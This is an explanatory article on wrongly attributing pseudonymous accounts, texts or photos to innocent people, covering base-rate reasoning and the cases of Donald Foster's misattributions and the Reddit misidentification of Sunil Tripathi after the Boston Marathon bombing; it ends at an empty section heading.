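# Wrongful attribution of pseudonymous identities to innocent people

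## What a wrongful attribution is and why coincidences mislead

A wrongful attribution is a false claim that a named person runs an anonymous account, wrote a pseudonymous text or appears in a photograph. Scholars, magazine reporters, film-makers and forum users have publicly made such claims, and more recently so have AI chatbots. Often the person named has no connection to the matter.

A persona is an account, pen name or other public identity whose operator's legal name is unknown. An attribution is the claim that a named person operates a persona or is an unidentified figure. An uninvolved person has no connection to the persona or event but is named anyway. Deanonymization means working out the legal identity of a persona's operator, rightly or wrongly.

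Doxxing (also spelt doxing) means publishing someone's identity or private details so that others can find or contact them. In *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech*, Douglas distinguishes three types by what the target loses. Deanonymising doxxing removes anonymity, targeting doxxing removes obscurity by revealing a location, and delegitimising doxxing removes credibility. An innocent person who is wrongly named had no secret identity to lose, but can still lose obscurity and credibility because of someone else's conduct. Douglas also warns against treating anonymity as a sign of guilt, and cites the sociologist Gary Marx's list of fifteen socially desirable reasons for it.

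### Accounts, texts and faces

Investigators who name the wrong operator for an account have usually matched biographical details to the wrong person. The account reveals its operator's profession, region and waking hours, and an investigator looks for someone who fits. There may not be a single right answer, because several people can share an account or one can hand it to another.

The evidence for who wrote an unsigned text is usually its subject matter and style. Stylometry means inferring who wrote a text from measurable habits such as word choice, spelling and punctuation. Some current systems, such as the one in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026), give those measurements to a language model, which compares the text with each possible author. But the samples need to be roughly alike in genre and register, and an editor's changes can obscure an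 author's habits, as *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) cautions.

People who put the wrong name to an unidentified face are misled by a resemblance. The match may come from a viewer who thinks they recognise the person, or from face-recognition software that compares the picture with a gallery of known faces and returns a ranked list for a human to review.

The reasoning is much the same in all of these cases. An investigator starts with a description, finds someone who fits it strikingly well, and concludes that this must be the person. The fit may be real, but the investigator has not counted how many other people fit too.

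### One in 100,000

Suppose a persona has revealed enough about its operator that only 1 adult in 100,000 would fit. In a population of 10 million adults, about 100 people would fit by chance, so a match is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, work through the logic with a toy known as the island problem. Someone has committed a murder on an island with N + 1 inhabitants, and the culprit left a trace of some characteristic that a fraction P of people share. Police arrest an islander at random, and he has it. The culprit certainly has the characteristic, and so, on average, do N × P of the innocent islanders. With nothing else to tell them apart, the chance that the arrested man is the culprit is

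1 / (1 + NP).

If a culprit lives among 100 innocent islanders and has a characteristic that 0.4% of people share, an islander found to have that characteristic has about a 71% chance of being the culprit. A prosecutor might be tempted to say 99.6%. With 10 million innocent people and clues that fit 1 in 100,000, the chance that a person who fits is the culprit drops to 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

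The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of confusing the chance that an uninvolved person would fit the clues (1 in 100,000) with the chance that a person who fits is uninvolved (100 in 101). A related mistake is to ignore the base rate, which is how likely someone is to be the right person before anyone looks at the evidence. For a random adult in this example, the base rate is about 1 in 10 million. By the same formula, a 95% chance that a person who fits is the right one would take clues that fit only about 1 person in 190 million.

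The clues still have some value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls dismissing such evidence as worthless the defense attorney's fallacy, and illustrates it with a blood match that 5% of people would produce by coincidence. In a town of 10,000, about 500 people match, so any one of them is very unlikely to be the source, but the match has still raised the chance from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 500. In the larger example, the clues have multiplied the chance about 100,000 times, which justifies a closer look at the person but is far from enough to justify naming them.

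The 1-in-100,000 figure is also suspect, because people tend to reach such numbers by multiplying the frequencies of separate clues, which is valid only when the clues are independent. For example, if 1 adult in 500 is a nurse and 1 in 500 works nights in a hospital, multiplying gives 1 in 250,000, or 40 people in 10 million. But if half of the night workers are nurses, 10,000 people fit both descriptions. Clues about a persona are nearly always correlated like this, since a person's job, vocabulary, opinions and home region tend to go together.

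### The candidate pool

How much the clues prove depends heavily on the candidate pool, the set of people an investigator or a model searches for a match. In the figures below, the clues always fit 1 in 100,000 people, and only the size of the pool changes. We assume the right person is in the pool.

| Other people in the pool | Uninvolved people who fit, on average | Chance that a person who fits is the right one |
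|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

An investigator who can restrict the search to 1,000 people is therefore in a very good position, provided there is a sound reason for the restriction. Often there is no such reason, and the pool is just the people the investigator has heard of, or those who have left enough public writing to compare. If there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the operator is among those 1,000, the only member who fits is about as likely to be the wrong person as the right one.

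Statisticians have disagreed about whether searching through many people weakens a match. In 1996 the US National Research Council recommended multiplying the probability of a coincidental DNA match by the number of profiles searched in the database. Mortera and Dawid reject the conclusion that a match from a large search is therefore nearly worthless. Each person the search rules out is one fewer alternative candidate, so a lone match becomes stronger evidence, and it is conclusive if the search covered the whole population. I don't think this should reassure amateur detectives.

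An amateur who checks 1,000 people out of 10 million and stops at the first good fit has ruled out almost nobody, so the chance that the match is correct is still about 1 in 101.

### The best match is not a good match

Unlike a DNA search, which can return no match, a ranked list always has somebody at the top, even when the right person isn't on it. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out that if a face search covers a gallery that lacks the person pictured, any name it returns must be wrong. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) treats this as a central problem of the technology, because the user generally doesn't know whether the person is in the gallery.

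In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) took galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 booking photographs and excluded every picture of the person sought. Software picked the closest remaining face, and the researchers placed it in a lineup with five others. The larger the gallery, the more often witnesses made a wrong identification, and the more confident they were in it. This doesn't contradict Mortera and Dawid. In their analysis, a lone match gains strength because the search might have found the right person and ruled out the others. In this experiment, the right person had been excluded, so a larger gallery could only supply a closer look-alike.

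People are poor at noticing that the right answer is missing. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 online volunteers a picture of a perpetrator beside three candidate faces, all of them presumably innocent look-alikes. Volunteers could answer "none of them", but 74% picked somebody in one task and 57% did in the other. The look-alikes weren't very close, and only one scored above the midpoint of the similarity scale across the pilot and the main study.

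*Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* describes an older experiment in which the psychologist Gary Wells removed the culprit from a lineup without replacing him. Most witnesses picked another face instead of rejecting the lineup. Wells took this to mean that witnesses compare the faces with one another and choose the closest. Later modelling by Clark and Gronlund reproduced these wrong choices without that assumption, so the mental process behind them remains in dispute.

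Authorship attribution is harder when the true author may not be among the candidates. Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals*, found that a simple classifier was nearly perfect when the true author was sure to be a candidate, but that a large, open pool required more robust methods. Newer tests include this difficulty by design, and *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) leaves 100 of its 200 test authors out of the gallery of candidates.

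When the right person is not among the candidates, the correct response is to abstain, or decline to name anyone because the evidence is too weak. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) make abstention part of the task in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They count naming the wrong person when the right one is a candidate separately from naming anyone when the right one is absent. Language models don't abstain reliably. When *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, eight current models declined to answer only about 5 percentage points more often on average.

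### Clues found after the name

Once investigators have a name, they usually find more evidence, and it tends to feel like confirmation. Most of it should count for much less than the clues they found before they had the name.

Coincidences mislead partly because checking many details turns up some matches by chance. Suppose the investigator now checks 50 details of the candidate's life, and each has a 1-in-10 chance of resembling something about the persona. About five will match even if the candidate is uninvolved. Those five look damning if the investigator leaves out the 45 that didn't match. The same search would have found about as many matches for each of the other hundred or so people who fit the original description.

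Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in line with what one already believes, accounts for the rest. Police who have a suspect tend to search for more incriminating evidence about that suspect and ignore evidence to the contrary, according to *Justice at Risk?*. In one task set by Stewart and Kukucka, each face came with a randomly assigned biographical detail. The face of the man described as having committed similar crimes before drew 51% of the wrong identifications, compared with the third expected from an even split. In the other task, a randomly assigned computer confidence score changed how similar the faces looked to people but not whom they picked. These were untrained volunteers, and the two tasks also differed in the race of the men pictured, so the contrast between biography and score may not hold up.

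The general effect is better supported. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that expertise, willpower and technology do not remove this bias. He proposes that examiners study and record the features of the unknown trace before they look at the suspect. Otherwise the suspect influences how they interpret the evidence, which makes the argument circular.

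Dror also warns of double counting. If a second investigator knows whom the first one suspects and then reports a similar writing style, the second finding already reflects the first suspicion. When twenty people in a forum thread agree on a name, they may have only one piece of evidence, which nineteen of them are repeating.

### What a denial is worth

A bare denial from an accused person carries very little information. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by comparing how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. An uninvolved person will almost certainly deny being behind the persona, but so will most operators who have tried to hide their identity.

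If every uninvolved person would deny it and 95% of real operators would too, the ratio is 0.95. A denial then lowers the chance in the earlier example from 1 in 101 to about 1 in 106. Treating the denial, or its tone, as a sign of guilt would be just as mistaken, unless there is reason to think that real operators deny things differently.

A denial is more useful when it includes details that others can check. Proof that the person was undergoing surgery while the persona was answering questions live could settle the case, if only one person runs the account. Even then, witnesses who support an alibi can change their minds. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* cites research in which witnesses stopped supporting an innocent suspect's alibi after learning that the suspect had confessed.

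### Who bears the cost

A person who guesses right may get a scoop or the admiration of a forum, and usually loses little by guessing wrong. Internet mobs rarely face consequences for the damage they do, as The Next Web (2017) noted in an article on online hunts for wrongdoers. A guess can therefore look worthwhile at odds that would be indefensible if the guesser had to face the consequences of being wrong. If 101 people each name a different one of the 101 adults who fit the clues, one of them will be right and can take the credit, while 100 uninvolved people will have to explain themselves.

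Douglas, who defends some doxxing of people who spread hate speech, accepts that it carries a significant risk of naming innocent people. His condition is that anyone who names the wrong person must take responsibility for correcting the error. This is reasonable but hard to enforce against a crowd, and a correction helps only if it reaches the people who saw the accusation.

The person named never agreed to any of this, and need not be famous or have done anything wrong to become a target. Douglas (2016) observed that it seems to be enough for someone else on the internet to take an interest. An uninvolved person may first hear of the persona from strangers who write to them about it. The most natural reply is that they have nothing to do with it, but the arithmetic makes that denial nearly worthless as evidence.

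## The scholar who named the wrong man as "Jameson" (1997)

In June 1997 Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College in New York State, claimed that the person posting about a child's murder under the name Jameson was the victim's half-brother. He also named the half-brother as the prime suspect in the murder. Foster was known for identifying anonymous writers, and the year before he had correctly named the journalist Joe Klein as the author of *Primary Colors*, an anonymous novel about Bill Clinton's presidential campaign. Jameson was actually Sue Bennett, a North Carolina woman who followed the case online.

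### Two good guesses

Foster's first success came while he was trying to publish his argument that Shakespeare wrote *A Funeral Elegy*, a poem signed only "W.S." An anonymous reviewer had written an unsympathetic report on it. According to The Village Voice's *Scrawler I.D*, Foster read the report closely, looked up a few relevant scholars and wrote a friendly letter to Samuel Schoenbaum, who was the reviewer. Twelve years later, the Shakespeare attribution reached the front page of The New York Times. Journalists then asked Foster who had written *Primary Colors*, and after he named Klein, the authorities began calling too.

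Both problems had few candidates. Few people were qualified to review a technical study of a disputed poem from Shakespeare's time. Whoever wrote *Primary Colors* had to know Clinton's campaign well, and the obvious candidates were professional writers with plenty of signed work to compare. Klein denied writing the book for months before he admitted it, so Foster had also seen a denial turn out to be false.

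Vassar Quarterly's *Vassar Today* (2001) credits Foster with helping identify and convict Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. But the FBI arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, and CBS News' *Key Words In The Ransom Note* dates Foster's work on the case to 1997. Comparing a text with the writing of a man already in custody is much easier than finding an unknown writer among millions.

### What Jameson seemed to know

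JonBenét Ramsey, aged six, died in her family's home in Boulder, Colorado, in December 1996. Her mother reported finding a ransom note, and searchers found the girl's body in the house later that day. Foster volunteered to help the investigators. Bennett told CBS News that Jameson caught Foster's attention in May 1997. Jameson had written hundreds of posts and seemed to know a lot about the murder and the Ramseys. Foster analysed the posts and decided that JonBenét's 20-year-old half-brother had written them. In a June 10 letter to a literary agent, he announced that he had solved the crime.

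The inference seems to have rested on the writer's style, knowledge of the case and apparent closeness to the family. A stranger who follows a case closely can easily show the same signs. By early March the city had issued 32 numbered news releases about the case, and the press was covering it constantly. Westword's *The Mom Squad* describes one enthusiast, known online as Mrs. Brady, who started her day by searching the internet for the latest news and posting links for others. After five months of following the case this way, a stranger might well know more of the published facts than a grieving relative.

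Unpublished facts would have been far better evidence. In January the Boulder police announced that only they and the killer knew certain details, according to a series of press releases that begins with the City of Boulder's *Update on Homicide Investigation* (1996). A post containing one of those details would have deserved urgent attention, even if it looked amateurish.

Jameson also defended the Ramseys fiercely, as a relative might, but so did a faction of amateur sleuths who believed that an intruder had killed the girl. Foster had only Jameson's words on a screen, and no physical evidence to help resolve this ambiguity. A single letter, by contrast, can carry many clues, including postmarks, fingerprints, handwriting and DNA, which Foster (2001) discusses in *Policing Anonymity*, a paper for a police audience.

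Some invented numbers show how weak the inference was. Suppose 10 people are close to the family, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of posting hundreds of anonymous messages about the murder. Another 1,000 strangers are following the case obsessively, and 1 in 50 of them posts with the same apparent knowledge and sympathy. On average that gives 0.1 insiders and 20 strangers. The chance that such a writer is an insider is then about 1 in 200, and the chance that the writer is one particular insider is even lower.

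Even if the half-brother had been Jameson, that would not have made him a murderer. A young man whose sister had been killed would have every reason to write about it at length. Police had also announced, four days after the murder, that the adult children were out of state at the time. On March 6, three months before Foster's letter, police publicly cleared him and his adult sister, "to relieve them of stress caused by inappropriate speculation".

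The mistake also hurt Bennett, who told CBS News she was devastated that someone could read her posts and conclude that their author might have tortured and killed a child.

### Eight days later

On June 18 Foster wrote to JonBenét's mother, Patsy Ramsey, to offer his help. In the letter, quoted in Crime Library's *Murder of JonBenet Ramsey*, he told her he knew she was innocent and wrote, "I would stake my professional reputation on it." He thought the ransom note looked like the work of a young adult with an adolescent imagination, overheated by true crime and Hollywood thrillers. That would also describe the 20-year-old he already suspected, so his theory about Jameson may have influenced how he read the note. The family turned down his offer.

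Foster later gave investigators a report that tied Patsy Ramsey to the note, according to sources who spoke to CBS News. This reversed a view he had claimed to be certain of. The later attribution is disputed. A former lead detective relied on it, but the district attorney cleared the Ramsey family in a 2008 letter covered in Crime Magazine's *The Murder of JonBenét Ramsey*.

When CBS asked Foster about the Jameson story, he said that he had just been speculating and had "never publicly accused anyone of anything". The letter to the agent was private, but a literary agent's job is to sell books. Foster had also announced that he had solved a murder, which people don't usually do when they are only speculating. The day after the broadcast, he was unworried. "I think my past work more than speaks for itself," he said, according to the journalist Mike Sula.

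### The Shakespeare attribution fails

A large part of that past work was on *A Funeral Elegy*. Foster had told CBS News that vocabulary and grammar could now be shown to be distinctive of Shakespeare in a way no other poet came close to matching. This claim about rarity is only as reliable as the search for other poets who fit.

Other scholars had objected early on. Sidney Thomas, one of the letter writers in *Attributing A Funeral Elegy*, found the verse pedestrian and was distressed by Foster's confidence in the poem's importance. Another correspondent proposed Elizabeth Cary as the author. Foster thought the rival attributions failed because they were wrong, and he may have been right about the early ones.

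In 2002 the French scholar G. D. Monsarrat argued that the poem looked like the work of the dramatist John Ford, and Foster conceded that Monsarrat might well be right. Kathman (2002), who had defended Foster for years, also came to regard Ford as the more likely author in *Don Foster and the Funeral Elegy, 2002*. Foster could have made the comparison earlier, since he had edited a poem attributed to Ford for Vassar's online archive.

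Foster deserves credit for conceding in public. In *An elegy to the error*, he pointed out that there still wasn't enough evidence to convict Ford beyond reasonable doubt, and that courts demand more of an attribution than literary journals do. "Personal opinions are not evidence," he wrote. The Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader* partly blames the rewards for finding a new poem by Shakespeare, which is front-page news in a way that a bad poem by John Ford isn't.

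### The anthrax letters

Unlike the Shakespeare mistake, Foster's next famous attribution harmed a living suspect. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI sent Foster a few documents early in the investigation, but he did most of his detective work on his own initiative. In October 2003, little more than a year after he gave up the *Elegy*, Vanity Fair published his article "The Message in the Anthrax", which pointed to Steven Hatfill, a doctor and former Army biodefence researcher. The Justice Department had already called Hatfill a "person of interest", but Foster went well beyond repeating that suspicion.

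In *Hatfill v. Foster*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2005) summarised the article in detail. Foster first presented his credentials, including his work on the Unabomber and Ramsey cases and his identification of Klein. He then argued that the writer was an American scientist. Some of his argument was reasonable, such as the observation that the letters used the American order for dates. But McMahon noted that most of the clues pointing to a biodefence scientist were not literary. Foster was famous for comparing texts, but here he was mostly matching a man's biography to a series of events.

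Foster also interpreted the textual clues flexibly. One letter misspelt the name Troxler as "Toxler", which he attributed to the writer's habit of writing words like "toxin". The letters also misspelt "penicillin", which he described as a scientist's deliberate attempt to look ignorant, in a 2002 press quotation preserved in *Professor Don Foster's "Forensic Linguistics"*. Either reading could be right, but if both accidental and deliberate misspellings suggest a scientist, it is hard to see what misspelling would have counted against the theory.

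Foster also matched Hatfill's movements to the postmarks of earlier hoaxes and wrote that the attacks "appeared to trail him like a vapor cloud". One hoax letter was postmarked in London while Hatfill was attending a course in Swindon, England. The anthrax letter to Senator Tom Daschle had the return address "Greendale School". Foster couldn't find such a school in New Jersey, where the letter was mailed, but after learning that Hatfill had lived in Rhodesia, he found a Greendale near the medical school there.

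Another link, which McMahon called tenuous, began with a Throckmorton Middle School that Hatfill had mentioned in an interview. Foster searched the internet and found a Throckmorton science centre at a university in Kansas, the state where Hatfill had gone to college. Anyone who searches this freely will find connections. A specialist in bioterrorism will also tend to be near bioterrorism conferences, laboratories and scares, so the coincidences were not independent.

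Near the end of the article, Foster compared Hatfill with Richard Jewell, the man wrongly suspected of bombing the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. He said he had helped direct attention to the real bomber, then gave his opinion that "Hatfill is no Richard Jewell". He offered this earlier success as a reason to believe the new accusation.

### The suit and the settlement

Hatfill sued Foster, Vanity Fair's owner Condé Nast, and Reader's Digest, which had printed a condensed version of the article as "Tracking the Anthrax Killer". The New York Sun's *Hatfill Settles $10M Libel Lawsuit* puts the claim at $10 million. The defendants argued that the Vanity Fair article merely reported on the FBI's investigation, or was only an opinion. In November 2005 McMahon rejected both arguments and let the libel claims proceed. Foster had written that Hatfill would remain innocent until proven guilty, but McMahon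 thought this did not undo the accusation. At that stage she had to assume that Hatfill's allegations were true, and she did not rule on whether the article was false.

A later ruling in *Hatfill v. Foster*, in February 2006, went partly against Hatfill. McMahon found that he and his lawyers had misled her about where he had lived, and she applied the law of Washington, D.C., instead of Virginia law. But she also wrote that the investigations had turned up no hard evidence linking him to the letters.

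The parties settled in February 2007. In a joint statement, Condé Nast and Foster denied intending to imply that Hatfill was the attacker, and retracted that implication to the extent that readers might find it in the article. Reader's Digest issued a similar statement, and Hatfill's lawyer published both texts in *Dr. Steven J. Hatfill's Defamation Lawsuit Against Vanity Fair and Readers Digest*. *Hatfill settles with Vanity Fair* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2007) reported that the magazines would not disclose any further terms. The retraction was limited because it did not admit that the article had implied Hatfill's guilt, though McMahon had thought it hard to read the Jewell comparison any other way.

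The government settled Hatfill's separate case against it in 2008. JURIST's *DOJ Hatfill anthrax settlement may moot contempt case against reporter Locy* (2008) lists the terms as $2.825 million immediately and $150,000 a year for 20 years. That August, the Justice Department told his lawyer it had concluded that he was not involved in the mailings.

### What one famous success is worth

A correct attribution is weaker evidence of skill than it appears. Suppose 100 people try to identify an anonymous author. Ten are experts who are right 80% of the time, and the other 90 are right 10% of the time. On average, 8 experts and 9 of the others will get it right. If all we know about someone is that they succeeded, the chance that they are an expert rises from 10% to 47%, and the chance that their next attribution is correct is only about 43%. If that attribution is wrong, the chance that the following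 one is correct drops to about 22%.

This also assumes that the next problem is equally hard. Klein was a professional writer in a small group of plausible authors, while Jameson could have been almost anyone with an internet connection. An analyst who is excellent at picking an author from a small group may have no special ability to find one among so many people.

Bennett argued that if Foster was wrong with so much of her writing to work from, nobody should give him any credibility on the ransom note. That goes a little too far, because comparing a note with the writing of known suspects is a different task from finding an unknown poster. But she had a point about the quantity of text. By her account, Foster had thousands of pages of her writing as Jameson, while the ransom note was only about 370 words long.

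In the cases above with reasonably clear outcomes, Foster was right about Schoenbaum and Klein and wrong about Jameson and Hatfill, and he gave up his claim about the *Elegy*. Five well-known cases are too few and too unusual to give an error rate. A fair estimate would need every name he settled on, including those he told only a few people. For example, anyone judging him by his published work in the summer of 1997 would have known about Klein but not about the letter to the literary agent.

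## Reddit and Sunil Tripathi (2013)

In a single night in April 2013, users of Reddit and Twitter wrongly identified a man in a photograph as Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. The man in the photograph was one of the two who had bombed the Boston Marathon that week. Tripathi had died on March 16, the day he disappeared and 30 days before the bombing, but his family was still looking for him.

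### The hunt before there were suspects

Two bombs exploded near the marathon's finish line on the afternoon of Monday, April 15, killing three people and injuring 264. A user of Reddit, a discussion site made up of volunteer-moderated forums called subreddits, soon created one called r/findbostonbombers. Its members searched photographs of the crowd for people who seemed out of place. According to BBC News' *Boston bombing*, they thought it suspicious that a spectator was not looking at the race, or that a shoulder bag sagged. They gave the people they picked out labels such as Blue Robe Man and Green Hat Guy.

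Dozens of users insisted that they would publish no names and would send their clues only to the FBI. But by Wednesday night someone had found the Facebook pages of two of the labelled men, according to The Daily Beast's *How the Internet Accused a High School Student of Terrorism* (2013). Both were innocent, though the New York Post soon put them on its front page under the headline "Bag Men".

This part of the hunt had almost no chance of working. Many people carry bags at a marathon, and the users could not check whether any of them was a bomber. Hern (2013), in *When crowdsourcing goes wrong*, noted that neither of the real suspects had appeared in any of Reddit's searches, which means that everyone the users singled out was the wrong person.

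### 5:10 p.m.: two faces and two hats

At 5:10 p.m. on Thursday, April 18, the FBI released photographs and video of two men it called Suspect 1 and Suspect 2. In *FBI Press Conference Opening Statement on Suspect Photos* (2013), Richard DesLauriers, the agent in charge in Boston, said the two seemed to be together and that Suspect 2 had put down a backpack at the site of the second explosion. He believed friends, neighbours, co-workers or relatives would recognise them, and asked those people to phone the FBI or use its website. He also told the public to disregard all other photographs and to take no action on their own.

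The FBI gave no height, age or name for the suspects and described them only by the colour of their hats, as a presenter pointed out in PBS NewsHour's *FBI Releases Photos of Suspects at Briefing*. A Boston radio reporter on the same programme thought the blurry pictures showed men in their mid-20s. Suspect 2 was 19, so even a careful viewer could misjudge his age by several years.

Investigators released the pictures partly to calm online rumours, according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2013). But the release also gave people who had spent three days looking for suspicious faces official pictures to match to a person.

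### 7:39 p.m.: a resemblance

Within a few hours, several Twitter users said that Suspect 2 looked like Tripathi. According to *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014), the most influential was a woman who had gone to high school with him, who posted at 7:39 p.m. On Reddit, a user called pizzatime linked to news reports of the disappearance under the title "Is missing student Sunil Tripathi Marathon Bomber #2?"

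It isn't clear whether the schoolmate's tweet or the Reddit discussion came first. Starbird and colleagues place the discussion shortly after the tweet, and KPBS's *How Social Media Smeared A Missing Student As A Terrorism Suspect* (2016) also reports that Reddit users picked it up from her. NPR's *The Anatomy Of A Reddit Rumor* dates a Reddit post with side-by-side pictures to very early on Friday. There was more than one such post, so these accounts may describe different ones.

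The schoolmate's remark was the best evidence anyone produced that night, because she had met Tripathi. But she was comparing a blurry picture with someone she had known in high school, and she reported only a likeness. If she had phoned the FBI, she would have done what DesLauriers had asked.

Strangers then compared the two faces in side-by-side pictures. Such a picture is like a lineup with one person in it. Viewers see how closely Tripathi resembles the suspect but not how closely many other dark-haired young men do, and whoever makes the picture can pick the most similar photograph. The people who shared these comparisons made the likeness look more impressive without adding any information about Tripathi.

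### How a disappearance came to look like evidence

Tripathi's absence had an ordinary and much sadder explanation. He had struggled with depression and had left behind his phone and a short note, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunil Tripathi body found; Brown student was misidentified in Boston bombing*. Anyone who already suspected him could read the same facts as signs that he had gone into hiding to plan an attack.

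Tripathi's disappearance was also why people had his photo to compare with Suspect 2. His family had spent a month publicizing his picture in the news and on social media, and their Facebook page drew nearly 250,000 views in its first week. Thousands of other young men may have looked as much like Suspect 2, but no one had been campaigning to make their faces known.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the coincidence proved. Suppose a million young men could have been the person in the photograph, and 1 in 1,000 of them would look like him in a picture of that quality. If 1 in 10,000 young men is missing, then on average only 0.1 innocent men would be both missing and look-alikes, so finding one seems extraordinary. But a bomber is also unlikely to be the subject of a month-long public search. If 1 in 1,000 bombers would be, ten times the ordinary rate, the chance that a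 missing look-alike is the bomber is about 1%.

Some Reddit users made a version of this argument at the time, as Angry Asian Man's *Sunil Tripathi is still missing. And is not a bombing suspect* records. They asked why someone planning an attack would first cause a search that put his picture all over the news. They also pointed out that Tripathi was six feet tall and Suspect 2 didn't look that tall, and that the suspect's hair was too long.

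Height was potentially the most useful of these points. Judging it by eye from a photograph is unreliable, but investigators can measure it against a doorway or street sign of known size. A confirmed mismatch would have ruled Tripathi out, whereas even a good facial match would have left many other candidates. Hair was a weaker objection, since nobody knew what his looked like after a month away.

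Other users were uncomfortable with the idea. Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* quotes a thread in which one wrote, "Leave the missing guy alone." These objections had little effect, perhaps because photographs are easier to share than arguments about probability.

At this stage the rumour was still fairly small. Starbird and colleagues counted roughly one to three tweets a minute linking Tripathi to the bombing between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., most of them speculative. But calls, emails and Facebook posts accusing him had begun reaching his family at about 7:30 p.m., according to Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect* (2013). His brother Ravi later described opening as many laptops as possible to delete the messages. The family took the page down at about 10 p.m.

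### 2:43 a.m.: the police scanner

Late that evening the real bombers killed a police officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Police chased them into the suburb of Watertown, where the two sides exchanged gunfire. Thousands of people followed the pursuit online, and some listened to police scanners and posted what they heard on Reddit. The radio traffic was live, but it was fragmentary and easy to mishear.

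At 2:42 a.m. a Twitter user who had been following the Tripathi rumour praised people for trying to "be right, not first". A minute later he tweeted that the Boston police had identified two suspects, and named Tripathi as the second. Seven minutes later, another user posted almost the same sentence but attributed the names to the police scanner.

The police had not named Tripathi. International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners* reports that its writer listened a dozen times to the scanner audio from around the time of the tweet and heard nothing resembling Tripathi's name. Several groups of volunteers searched the scanner recordings and transcripts and didn't find it either.

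The other name did come from the radio. An officer had read out the surname of a man with no connection to the bombing and begun to spell it with "M as in Mike". Someone took "Mike" for his first name, as CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains. Tripathi's name had been circulating on Reddit and Twitter all evening, but nobody seems to have established how it got into the tweet. Perhaps the user repeated someone else's mistake, or mistook the rumour for something he had heard.

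The tweet came from someone who already knew the Reddit theory, but it looked like strong confirmation to people who had seen the earlier posts. This is the double counting that Dror warns about, made worse because there was no second investigator.

Starbird and colleagues found that false tweets about Tripathi jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690 between 2:40 and 3 a.m. The true numbers were probably higher, because their collection captured at most 50 tweets a second and had several outages. People had mostly been asking whether Tripathi was the bomber, but now they were announcing that the police had said so, and anyone who repeated it could feel they were passing on news instead of making an accusation.

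### 3 a.m. to 7 a.m.: the journalists

Reporters could have asked the Boston police or the FBI about the story, or looked for someone with a recording of the scanner, but some repeated it before checking. According to Mother Jones, employees of BuzzFeed and Politico helped spread the claim. So did a Connecticut news anchor and a social media editor at Newsweek and The Daily Beast, who later asked for the family's email address to apologise.

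Others phoned the family. Sangeeta Tripathi, Sunil's sister, missed 58 calls between about 3 and 4 a.m. Her mother kept wanting to answer in case it was Sunil. One reporter left a voicemail stating as fact that her brother had been identified on the police scanner as a potential suspect. Calling people before publishing an accusation about them is normally good practice, but the family could not have known what the police were saying on the radio. Neal Broffman, who made a documentary about the case, told CJR that a journalist shouldn't make such a call based on hearsay.

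These reporters also made the story look better supported. Reddit users could now cite journalists, who were relying on Twitter posts based on a scanner report that nobody had heard. The moderator of r/findbostonbombers later said that several users and other sources had heard Tripathi identified and "believed it to be confirmed".

NBC's Pete Williams refuted the rumour early on Friday morning, and authorities named the real suspects as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Starbird and colleagues say the announcement came at around 6:40 a.m.; KPBS says 7. Tamerlan had died after the shootout, and police arrested Dzhokhar that evening.

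Twitter users did correct one another, though slowly. Of the tweets that Starbird and colleagues collected, 22,819 spread the false claim about Tripathi and 4,485 corrected it, a ratio of about five to one. For another false rumour after the bombing, that a girl had died while running the race, the ratio was more than 44 to one. Corrections about Tripathi had begun to outnumber the false claims before the official announcement. Still, the announcement ended the rumour within a few hours, and a wrongly accused person's family can't count on police to identify the real culprit so quickly.

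### The family

The Tripathis had set up their Facebook page hoping Sunil might see it on a public library computer and call home. When the abuse forced them to close it, they believed they were cutting off a way to reach him. They contacted the FBI and other agencies during the night, but could do little to prove Sunil's innocence while he was missing. Sangeeta told Mother Jones they had hoped the investigation would move fast enough to clear him publicly.

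After the FBI named the Tsarnaevs, the calls stopped. The family then rang the news organisations that had been ringing and asked for help with the search. A few agreed, but most never rang back. The page went back up, and thousands of people posted photographs of messages to Sunil written on their hands.

On April 23, members of Brown's rowing team found a body in the water in Providence. Two days later, officials used dental records to confirm that it was Sunil Tripathi. He had died by suicide. False claims about him continued. The Christian Science Monitor quotes a Facebook user who claimed that racists had killed him over the mistaken identity, and who withdrew the claim only after another user pointed out how he had died.

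The online accusation therefore did not cause his death, but it added to his family's suffering while they still hoped to find him. His aunt Nina Taylor told KPBS that anyone who searches for his name will always find it linked to the bombing. Articles that clear him, including this one, also maintain that link.

### Reddit's apology and the rule that failed

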